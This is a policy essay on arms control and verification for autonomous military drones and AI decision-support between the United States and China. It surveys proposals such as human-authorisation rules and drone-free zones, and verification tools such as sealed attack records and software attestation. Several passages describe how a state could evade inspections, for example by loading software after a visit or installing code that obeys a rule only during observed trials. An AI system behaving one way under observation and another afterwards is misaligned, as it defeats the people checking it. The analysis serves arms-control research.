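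Agreements between navies also have a loophole that critics noticed before drones were common. UNCLOS Debate's *Five reasons why INCSEA agreements with China would be a bad idea* points out that such an agreement wouldn't cover the law enforcement vessels and fishing boats China often uses to confront foreign ships. Uncrewed craft make the loophole worse because it is hard to tell from outside who operates them. The United States would benefit from it too, since a private company has operated drone boats for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf.

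Kahl proposes a stricter rule for peacetime encounters such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships. A person would have to authorise any use of a weapon, including by AI-enabled craft. Unlike the shoot-second rule, this would stop a drone from returning fire by itself. An uncrewed boat that couldn't reach its operator might be lost, but that would be much less serious than a firefight nobody ordered. Negotiators would probably need an exception for weapons that protect people, such as a crewed ship's close-in gun. Sun also warns that the human role in such systems is often only "symbolic oversight".

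*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the United States and China could try an autonomous incidents agreement. The two governments have not yet signed anything like it.

### Signals that show a craft is autonomous

Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous a craft is. A captain who saw that a boat was steering itself would not mistake its failure to answer the radio for defiance. Fighter pilots already signal in a similar way when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath.

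But a navy could lie when it signals whether a craft is autonomous, because outsiders can't see autonomy the way they can see a missile. Shugart lists whether a craft is under remote control among the things outsiders can't readily check. Truthful signals also carry a risk, because a rival could identify the autonomous boats and provoke them to learn how their software responds. Many craft also switch between modes, and even their own operators have sometimes misunderstood what a system was doing. A captain who misread a signal and trusted it might be worse off than one who had no signal.

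Shugart's proposal for a distress signal is more promising. The signal would announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and that nobody effectively controls it. The owner usually gains from being truthful about this, because it wants to avoid blame for what the craft does next. In the collision example, such a signal from the drifting American boat could have warned nearby ships before anyone picked up a phone.

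### Shared testing standards

Militaries under pressure to keep up may put drones to sea before testing them properly. Horowitz and Scharre propose that governments develop common standards and publish how they test military AI, without revealing what a particular weapon can do. The United States already promotes legal reviews of new weapons while keeping the reviews private. Kahl wants the two countries to exchange testing principles and documents but not code. Sun suggests keeping detailed logs of errors, such as a drone misidentifying its target, so that engineers can work out what caused them.

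A drawback of better testing is that it gives the rival better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether an unreliable Chinese system is more dangerous to the United States than a reliable one. The answer depends on what the system does. If American help made China's boats better at avoiding collisions, everyone at sea would be safer, but if it made China's missiles better at recognising American destroyers, those ships would be in more danger. Cooperation could start with navigation. The two navies could draw up a list of test encounters, such as a boat adrift or one that ignores the rules, and each could test its own software on them at home.

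Such standards wouldn't fully solve the problem of two secret programs reacting to each other, because no list covers every encounter. But they could catch simple mistakes, such as assuming that every small boat will turn away.

### Areas closed to autonomous weapons

A stricter approach is to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, which would prevent them from meeting there and misinterpreting each other's actions. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones, airliner routes, areas that two countries both claim, and exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where a state controls resources.

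Drone-free zones would be hardest to agree on in the places where they would help most. A government may think that withdrawing its drones weakens its claim to an area or its right to sail there. Closing exclusive economic zones to drones would also restrict the United States much more than China, because American forces operate near China's coast and Chinese forces rarely need to patrol near the American coast. A zone around Taiwan would be hard to define without arguing about whose territory Taiwan is.

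Shugart suggests a more modest version, in which either military could announce during a crisis that its uncrewed craft in an area will operate unarmed. This would not address the territorial question, and both sides could continue surveillance. Aircraft could check some of the boats for visible weapons, but the promise would be harder to verify for underwater drones, which are out of sight.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has also considered protecting certain types of targets instead of places. Gardels writes in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* that in the early rounds, led by retired American general John Allen and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, both delegations agreed that future negotiations should settle which data and targets are off limits. Such a list would apply everywhere, so negotiators would not need to draw a boundary around Taiwan.

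### A ban on machines that target people

The UN secretary-general and the head of the ICRC want to ban autonomous weapons from targeting people. This would protect civilians whom a machine mistakes for fighters, and soldiers who are trying to surrender.

The ban would change little at sea. Shugart observes that targets in the air and at sea are mostly ships and aircraft, not individuals. An autonomous torpedo could kill hundreds of sailors by sinking a destroyer, without targeting a person. The ban would matter more on land, for example if Taiwan or China wanted drones to hunt infantry on a landing beach. Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that accurate machines could reduce loss of life, though this depends on how well they can tell people apart.

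Fu Ying doubted that governments could reach a global consensus on banning AI weapons. She called their militarisation "all but inevitable" and preferred to make them comply with existing law. That is close to the American position, and neither government seems likely to give up a whole category of weapon that the other could still build. A shared promise not to target people would still restrict both navies less than most other bans, so it would be odd to reject it without consideration.

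### Limits on numbers

A cap on how many armed drones each country may own or deploy would directly limit the build-up. It would also reduce the number of encounters that could go wrong and make it harder to overwhelm a defender with a sudden swarm. Arms control treaties have capped nuclear missiles, but the drone proposals by Horowitz, Scharre and Shugart follow the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement in not limiting numbers.

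An equal cap on drones would affect the two countries differently. It would preserve China's advantage in ships and missiles by limiting the cheap drones that the Pentagon means to offset it with. It would also make China limit an industry in which it can outproduce almost any other country. Each government would want the cap to limit the other's strengths.

Shugart thinks arms control for uncrewed systems is unlikely to succeed now that armies have seen what drones can do in Ukraine. He also doubts that anyone could easily count uncrewed systems in a given area, because they are often small and sometimes hard to detect.

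## Why is restraint in military AI hard to verify?

Small drones are hard to count, but it is harder to find out whether a person or the drone itself chooses each target. If an agreement let an American inspector examine a drone at a Chinese airfield, she could measure its wings, weigh its warhead and photograph its camera. She still wouldn't know which one chooses the targets, because the difference may lie entirely in the software.

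Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement, and judging that evidence. It doesn't have to catch every breach. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) cites a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought verification was effective if a country could detect any "militarily significant" violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification of limits on military AI often fails even this fairly forgiving test.

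### From the airframe to the battlefield

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind. Even visible sensors don't show whether a weapon is autonomous, since a human pilot needs a camera too. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but governments guard it closely, and Mittelsteadt warns that machine learning produces software that even talented engineers can't always decipher.

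Many weapons also have more than one mode. An inspector who finds a Patriot battery in manual mode learns only how the crew set it that day. Even a weapon in action can be hard to classify. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a test in which a Swedish drone selected a target and bombed it, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. The person had made most of the decision if the map marked one small field, but the drone had if it covered a whole district, and someone watching the flight from the ground couldn't tell how large the marked area was.

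Even if inspectors read the code and find nothing wrong, the owner can install different code after they leave, which is far quicker than building another missile. Lamberth and Scharre consider this a basic weakness of inspections. They also see a danger in leaving a device on the weapon to report every change. If a navy fixed an ordinary software fault just before a crisis, the alert might convince a rival that the navy was cheating.

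Governments also can't easily control the components, because civilians use them too. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer used in robots, in the wreckage of the drone. The investigators could also read the drone's recognition software because it was unencrypted. This evidence was useful, but they obtained it after three people had died, and a more careful manufacturer would have left less of it.

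Russia and Ukraine both use AI-guided drones. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) describes one fitted with the TFL-1, a guidance module from the company The Fourth Law. If autonomy comes in a module, an army could hide its drones' autonomy from inspectors by storing the modules elsewhere until the inspection is over.

Research on verifying agreements about AI has often focused on very large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject, and says verification would probably be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. A program that distinguishes a missile launcher from a timber lorry is far less capable than those systems.

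The last obstacle is that human control depends partly on what people do in combat, which inspectors couldn't verify even if both countries opened all their software to each other. Suppose a drone's software requires an operator to approve each target. Operators take a minute over each one in peacetime exercises, but in a war their commander tells them to approve everything, and they press the button every two seconds. The software hasn't changed, and its log still records a human approval for every strike. To find the violation, an inspector would have to watch the operators during the war, and neither side would allow that.

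Limits on AI in decision-support systems and nuclear command are even harder to verify, because using AI in them leaves no outward sign. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably couldn't observe whether a country was respecting limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Satellite images can't show whether a country is keeping a promise that a human will be "involved", like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen.

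A country might also break such a rule by accident. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned their restraint. A drone that attacked by itself because of a fault could similarly undermine an agreement on human control, since the other side couldn't tell the fault from cheating.

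### What a sample of drones can show

Some simple arithmetic shows which of these obstacles matter most. Suppose an agreement bans software that lets a drone choose its own targets. A country has 1,000 drones, 20 of them carry the forbidden software, and inspectors examine 100 at random. The chance that they find at least one violation is

P = 1 − C(980, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 0.88

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k drones from n, so the fraction is the chance that all 100 drones in the sample come from the 980 clean ones. As a rough check, each forbidden drone has a 90 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.9^20, or 0.12.

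These odds are good, and inspectors could raise them to 95 percent by examining 138 drones. They would catch a country that cheated with only two drones just 19 percent of the time, but Nitze could accept that because two drones wouldn't decide a war.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise forbidden software when they see it. If they recognised it only half the time, their chance of finding any would drop to about 0.64. That chance would still deter many governments, and inspectors could offset the drop by checking a larger sample.

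A larger sample doesn't help with timing or with switches:

| What the country does | Chance that inspectors find a violation | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the forbidden software on 20 drones during the visit | 0.88 | If they find it, the country has cheated |
| Loads the software after they leave | 0 | The drones were clean that day |
| Gives all 1,000 drones an autonomous mode and leaves it switched off | 0, if the agreement restricts only the use of the mode | The country could cheat at any time |

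In the second row, the chance of finding a violation stays at zero even if the inspectors examine all 1,000 drones. In the third, they find the capability on every drone, but having it does not violate the agreement. Negotiators could ban the mode itself, which would put every drone in the third row in violation. But both armed forces have reasons to want such a mode for when jamming cuts the radio link. Even if they agreed to give it up, a country could delete it before the visit and reinstall it afterwards, as in the second row.

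### Why not let inspectors see everything?

Inspectors could in principle live on every base and watch every software update, but governments refuse this because of what else the inspectors would learn. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory on that refusal. Under the theory, a deal must be transparent enough that a government expects to be caught if it cheats, but must reveal little enough that the monitoring side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it learns.

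Sometimes a country can check the other side's compliance with its own satellites, sensors and interception, which diplomats call national technical means. The two sides can then make what Coe and Vaynman call a "closed" deal, without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the inspected country cooperates. If cooperating would expose too much, they make no deal.

Their mathematical model shows why software makes a closed deal so difficult. Leaving out the cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, a closed deal is possible if

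[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is how much more the two countries together get from the deal than they would if it collapsed. G is what a country gains if its secret attempt succeeds.

A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so suppose that λ is 0.05 and τ is 0.9. The deal can then survive even if successful cheating would bring 18 times as much as the deal is worth. Software is quick to install and hard to detect, so suppose instead that λ is 0.9 and τ is 0.05. The deal then fails if successful cheating would bring even slightly more than the deal is worth. These numbers are invented, and a deal on software is probably more fragile than they suggest, because the model assumes that everyone learns at once when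 an attempt succeeds. In practice, a navy could keep its new drone software secret until the day it used it.

Arms control in the 1920s and 1930s fits this pattern. The great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because the British Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" if a rival started to build one. They didn't agree to limit aircraft, partly because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.

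Code that shows whether a military AI system follows the rules can also reveal military secrets. An inspector who reads a drone's recognition software to see whether it picks targets may also learn which shapes it attacks and which it ignores. If Chinese inspectors found that an American drone classified any vessel with fishing gear on deck as civilian, the PLA would know how to disguise its ships. The Pentagon would have good reason to keep those inspectors out even if it was obeying every rule.

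Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and forgetting this can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared for his life, with some reason, because the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

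Better technology doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to a possible agreement between the United States and China on training large AI models. It argues that software that is better at spotting violations is also better at extracting other secrets from the same data. A government also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored records with tools available ten years from now. It may then hand over less data, which makes the other side more suspicious and leads it to ask for more.

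Someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and Daley's example shows that engineers can't decide this alone. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

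### How the technology shapes the problem

Vaynman developed the idea further with another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. They look at two features of a technology, both of which Daley also uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how deeply it is built into the armed forces and the economy, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector would see.

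| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Missiles in silos: satellites can count them, and inspectors would see little else | Warships: outsiders can count them, so inspectors needn't go aboard |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: inspectors must go inside, but they see few other secrets | Small drones and most military AI: inspectors must look closely, and would see a great deal |

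The bottom right corner is the worst place for an agreement, but not all military AI belongs there to the same degree. A large uncrewed submarine doesn't look like a commercial vessel, so it is closer to the warships. A small quadcopter carrying a grenade is easy to confuse with a civilian one used for filming.

Decision-support software is probably the hardest to verify. To check whether officers consider each target in Maven, a Chinese inspector would have to sit beside them and watch their screens. She would see American intelligence, the positions of friendly units and the planned order of attack. Maven is so widely used that no part of the armed forces is isolated enough for her to do this safely.

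The theory needs an addition to cover human control. It concerns whether outsiders can tell military equipment from civilian equipment, but a drone that a pilot steers and a drone that picks its own targets are both plainly military. Even if American satellites could count every armed Chinese drone, the images would not show which ones needed a pilot.

### How inspectors checked missiles

American and Soviet inspectors once solved a problem that looks rather similar. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars.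 One difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25.

The Americans could check for those 20 centimetres. Up to 30 of them lived at Votkinsk and watched the gates day and night, though they could not enter the plant. They weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile at random and have its canister opened. They also installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to look inside the railcars. Soviet officials raised concerns, and the two sides changed the equipment and procedures before CargoScan began operating in March 1990, as FAS recounts. Experts also developed a detector that could tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

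The United States and the Soviet Union had needed years to find an inspection arrangement that revealed so little. Coe and Vaynman describe how the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that Soviet inspectors could use them to study American stealth technology and radar. Limiting permanent monitoring to one plant on each side made the risk acceptable. Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman has since argued that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). If so, the prospects for an agreement could improve without any new technology.

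The inspections worked well. The State Department (2001) counted 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles destroyed by May 1991. Over 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540. The inspections ended in May 2001, although the ban had no end date. By 2013 at the latest, the United States was raising concerns about Russian violations, and it left the treaty in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

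Very little of this applies to drones. A measurement at Votkinsk stayed valid because nobody could turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 by radio after it had left the gate, whereas a drone's software can be changed after an inspection. The treaty also banned the missile itself, so finding a single SS-20 anywhere after the deadline would have proved a violation, whatever its crew intended. Finding a drone that can be switched to autonomous operation would not prove a violation in the same way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sees some parallels in counting advanced chips, but finds that nuclear inspections offer no obvious model for checking software.

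### Limits that outsiders can see

Lamberth and Scharre draw a more hopeful lesson from the missile treaties. Negotiators often cared about nuclear warheads but limited missiles instead, because missiles were easier to see. Negotiators today could likewise restrict the size, weight, range or payload of drones and leave each country free to install whatever software it liked. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those with human pilots.

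Outside observers can already estimate the number and location of some weapons. The Mitchell Institute estimated how many converted J-6 fighters China had based near the Taiwan Strait without having inspectors at the airfields. If China agreed to move those aircraft 1,000 kilometres inland, American satellites could look for them at their old bases. This would reveal almost nothing about how the aircraft work.

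Behaviour at sea is often visible too, which is part of the appeal of a shoot-second rule for drone boats. Lamberth and Scharre admit that a navy could change this behaviour with an update, so past restraint doesn't guarantee future restraint, but the other navy would see the change. They also observe that arms control is easier between only two countries and in peacetime, which gives Washington and Beijing a better chance than the governments negotiating in Geneva.

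Limits on visible hardware require a country to give up more than a promise about software does, because they also restrict weapons that nobody objects to. The Pentagon is unlikely to give up all its small attack drones, including those with human pilots, to stop China from automating some of its own. Small drones are also the hardest to count by satellite. The limits that are easiest to check therefore apply mostly to large craft, such as converted fighters and big submarines.

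These limits would reduce the harm if nobody was in control of the weapons, but they would not show whether anyone was. A country with 50 armed drones near Taiwan would gain much less by switching them all to autonomous mode overnight than a country with 5,000 would. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a cap lowers G, the reward for successful cheating, so a deal can survive with weaker monitoring.

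## How could compliance be checked, and what is an unchecked promise worth?

During a war, neither Washington nor Beijing could confirm that a person had chosen every target the other side attacked. But they could gather evidence beforehand of what a weapon can do, and afterwards of who fired it. Researchers have designed methods for both, the kind of "technological verification" the senators asked for, but most are untried on real weapons.

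### Sealed records of attacks

The most detailed design comes from two physicists who want to ban autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it virtually impossible to prove that a drone has no autonomous mode. They looked for a way to prove, after an attack, that a person had ordered it. If the United States adopted their scheme, an attack by a remotely operated drone would go roughly like this:

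1. The operator and the responsible commander unlock the weapon with physical keys that carry their personal codes.
2. The console records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator orders the attack, software turns the last part of this recording into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint.
4. A device at the console stores the hash and the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because everyone knows how it works.
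5. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the missile leaves.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time and copy the hashes and times. The United States keeps the recordings.

If China later claimed that the drone had acted alone, the organisation could ask for the recording of that attack. Changing a single frame would produce a completely different hash, so the Americans couldn't edit the video without the inspectors noticing. The hash reveals almost nothing about the video. Mittelsteadt shows this with the Book of Genesis. A common hash function reduces its 39,808 words to 64 characters that nobody can easily turn back into the text.

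Gubrud and Altmann write that someone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". This seems too optimistic, because the database would also contain the time of each attack. A rival could count the attacks ordered from each console per hour and notice when a force was slowing down. Handing over a recording would reveal more, including how good the drone's camera is.

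A country could defeat the scheme by keeping some drones off the register and giving them no glass box. It could also claim to have lost an embarrassing recording in the fighting. An operator who approved every target without thinking would still produce flawless records. An innocent country could look guilty if jamming cut the link before the hash reached the drone.

The scheme suits large drones that return to base. A one-way attack drone destroys its glass box when it hits the target, so only the record at the console survives. The Pentagon wants hundreds of thousands of small attack drones, and inspectors could hardly visit them all.

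### Observed trials

A government could also invite its rival to watch it test a weapon. For example, American drones could hunt dummy targets on a range while Chinese officers choose when to jam the radio link. The officers would see whether the drones hold fire when they lose contact, and whether an operator can recall them once the link returns.

They would also learn how the drones respond to jamming, which would be valuable to the PLA. The Americans could reveal less by using an older model, but then the trial would provide little evidence about the newer ones.

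The simplest way to cheat in a weapons trial is to install software that follows the rule only for that day. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A trial therefore shows that a weapon can follow a rule, but not that it will do so once the trial is over. Trials of how unarmed boats avoid collisions would be a better start, since both navies want the boats to keep avoiding collisions afterwards.

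### Differences that satellites can see

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with bombers in SALT II, their 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) counts the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev as heavy bombers. But a country can also use a bomber's airframe for another job, such as refuelling aircraft.

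According to the agreed statements published by FAS, the SALT II treaty left a version of a heavy bomber out of its count only if the aircraft had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job. A missing bomb bay might qualify. The US Air Force later added curved fairings to the wings of B-52s that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could tell them from other B-52s.

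This method reveals little because the rival sees only the outside of the aircraft. It could distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones if the unarmed type had no place to attach a weapon. Cheating would require rebuilding aircraft, which takes time and may be visible.

It's much harder to think of a visible feature that would stop a drone from choosing its own targets. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. The cable shows that a person can steer the drone, but software on board could still take over.

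### Attestation of software

Attestation is a cryptographic proof that a device is running a particular piece of software. It is meant to stop a country from installing new code as soon as the inspectors leave.

Mittelsteadt's version starts with an inspection of only part of the drone. Inspectors can examine the software that fires the weapon, but not the operating system or other secret software. A short program called a checkpoint controls which instructions reach the firing software. It might accept target coordinates from the navigation software but accept the order to fire only from the operator's console. Inspectors have to understand the checkpoint and make sure that instructions can't reach the firing software any other way.

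Inspectors hash the open code and keep the result. A device on the drone hashes the installed code at intervals and broadcasts each new hash. If the new hash matches the original, the code hasn't changed, and if it differs, the inspectors come back.

The owner could cheat by giving the device a clean copy of the approved code to hash while a second computer ran something else. To rule this out, inspectors would have to know about every computer on board and how they connect. Broadcasting also gives away a drone's position, so any sensible commander would switch the device off in a war. In peacetime, the rival would learn from the changing hashes how often the owner updates the software.

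In attestation, a match proves only that the approved program is still there. The check would pass even if that program let an operator accept fifty targets with one click.

Mittelsteadt also suggests checks that don't require anyone to read code. Computers give off faint electromagnetic radiation as they work, and a sensor could learn a drone's normal pattern and report changes. In research funded by the Pentagon's research agency, a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But on a real drone, power lines, jamming and ageing circuits might also change the pattern. Inspectors could instead look for chips designed for AI, but a small drone may run AI on an ordinary processor. Current drones aren't built for any of these checks, and Mittelsteadt presents them as ideas that engineers still need to develop.

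A more ambitious idea is a chip that enforces the rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe tamper-resistant hardware meant mainly for data centres, and suggest that it might also be used to prove that a drone needs a human in the loop. They call this "quite speculative". Nobody knows how to translate such a commitment into a rule a chip can check, or how to stop the owner from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out. Commanders would also worry that an enemy might find a way to trigger the restriction.

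### Satellites, wreckage and insiders

The remaining methods don't depend on the owner's cooperation. National technical means such as satellites can count large craft and detect signs of testing. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials under autonomous control, which would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they argue that national intelligence and routine inspections together would make large-scale cheating too risky. Their argument is stronger for a new kind of submarine than for a software update, which engineers can test largely in simulation.

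Intercepting radio signals might also show whether an operator is sending signals to a drone. If a swarm manoeuvres for an hour without any radio traffic from an operator, it is probably steering itself. The silence doesn't prove that the swarm would choose its own targets, and a country could transmit meaningless signals to imitate an operator. This monitoring doesn't require the watched country to reveal anything it hasn't already exposed, but the accuser may have to show how good its sensors are to be believed.

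Captured weapons can provide much better evidence about software, as Ukrainian investigators found when they read the unencrypted code of a Russian drone. If inspectors had already registered a hash of the weapon's approved code, they could check the code in the wreckage against it. A mismatch would be hard to explain away. But the owner can encrypt the code or have the drone erase it on impact, and may claim that the finder altered it. Wreckage also tends to become available only after fighting has started.

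Captured weapons can even help to check a cap on numbers. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from serial numbers. If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards, and investigators find k of them with a highest number of m, a good estimate of the total is

N ≈ m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Six captured drones with a highest serial number of 420 would suggest a total of about 489. When the Allies used this method on German tanks, they estimated that 327 were built in August 1942. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. A country that knows the method can prevent such estimates by numbering its drones at random.

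Insiders can reveal things that no sensor would pick up. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain and described a huge biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had promised in a 1972 treaty not to have one, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. Western governments had long been suspicious, but satellite pictures of laboratories couldn't show whether they were right.

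*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret order to let drones choose their targets might pass through hundreds of officers, but three programmers could write the software. Whistleblowers may also reveal unrelated secrets, and a government could send fake whistleblowers. A Chinese officer who talked to foreign inspectors would risk being charged with espionage, so a programme would probably receive more reports from Americans than from Chinese.

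### What carries over from research on large AI models

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements deals with large models in data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a country uses them: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could provide separate evidence, so a country would have to evade all six to cheat undetected. The three that rely on people could start fairly soon, but a country could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

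Several papers from 2026 fill in parts of this scheme. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a verifier hashes and time-stamps all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so the owner can later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. As with the sealed attack record, the owner keeps the data but can't change it. The method also has the same gap, because it doesn't cover computers the owner never declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research itself, including some for finding covert projects.

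Smaller data centres are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips, if nobody is hiding them. These sites are recognisable by their large cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Power records can't by themselves distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

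The small computer in the Russian drone belongs to a family that uses at most about 60 watts. More than 160,000 of them would use as much power as one data centre large enough for satellites to find reliably. Washington could learn from monitoring that China was training a very large model, but not what a small model does aboard a drone. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips running for months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

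Decision-support systems fall somewhere in between. The language models that staff officers consult take enormous data centres to train, so an agreement could reveal that the models exist. But a headquarters needs far fewer chips to run a finished model, and the developer may have trained it as an ordinary commercial product. Even complete knowledge of the training wouldn't show whether a general was using the model to choose targets.

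The hashing, the interviews and the protection of whistleblowers carry over best, because they don't depend on the size of the model. So does the practice of testing a method before governments rely on it. Daley recommends joint experiments to find out what a monitoring system detects and what other information it leaks. He cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests. Diplomats later used those methods in the treaty banning the tests. He thinks a similar effort for AI would have to work much faster.

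### Which method suits which rule?

The table compares the methods against four rules that Washington and Beijing might adopt.

| Method | No automated nuclear launch | A human in major military operations | No autonomous weapons in a given area | A cap on numbers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Too late to help | Could show who ordered a strike | Could show whether a person fired | Covers registered weapons only | Untested design |
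| Observed trials | Too secret to show | Show that operators can stop a weapon, not that they will | Show behaviour on one day | No use | Possible now, but untested for this purpose |
| Visible differences | No use | No use | Could separate armed craft from unarmed ones | Useful for large craft | Used on bombers, untested on drones |
| Attestation | Possible in theory, but very intrusive | Could show that software asks for approval | Could show that approved code is installed | No use | Hashing is routine; the devices are untested on weapons |
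| National technical means | Almost no use | Little use | Can find large craft, but not tell whether they are autonomous | Good for large craft, poor for small drones | In use |
| Captured weapons | No use | A clue after fighting starts | May reveal an autonomous mode | Rough estimate from serial numbers | In use |
| Whistleblowers | Could expose a secret system | Could expose secret orders | Could expose secret orders | Could expose hidden stocks | Possible now, but doubtful in China |
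| Data-centre monitoring | No use | No use | No use | No use | Satellites can find large sites; most of the devices are untested |

A cap on large craft is the only one of these rules that governments could check fairly well with methods they already use. Negotiators could make the rule about areas easier to check by excluding all armed drones from a stretch of sea, so nobody has to work out which are autonomous. Satellites and patrols could then look for the large drones.

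The rule against automated nuclear launch is the hardest to check, but it may need checking least, because both leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves. The rule about major operations is nearly as hard to check, though it is also hard to break by accident.

### Promises that lasted without inspectors

Governments have kept some promises that no inspector checked. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) gives the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas as examples of agreements without formal verification. It also finds that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to whether states keep it. SALT II supports this, since the United States stayed within the treaty's main limits until 1986 even though the Senate never approved it.

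According to CNAS, armies usually restrain themselves in war because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation would be less effective at enforcing a promise to keep weapons under human control. Soldiers recognise a gas attack, but the crew of a ship hit by a drone can't tell whether a person chose to attack them. Their government might overlook a real violation, or retaliate for one that never happened.

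Many of the successful bans also required armies to give up very little. The ban on lasers that blind people permanently still allows lasers that dazzle them temporarily, which serve much the same purpose. Governments would probably keep a promise that a person will order every major operation, since commanders want to give those orders anyway. A promise that a person will approve every drone strike would be harder to keep as soon as an enemy began jamming the drones' communications.

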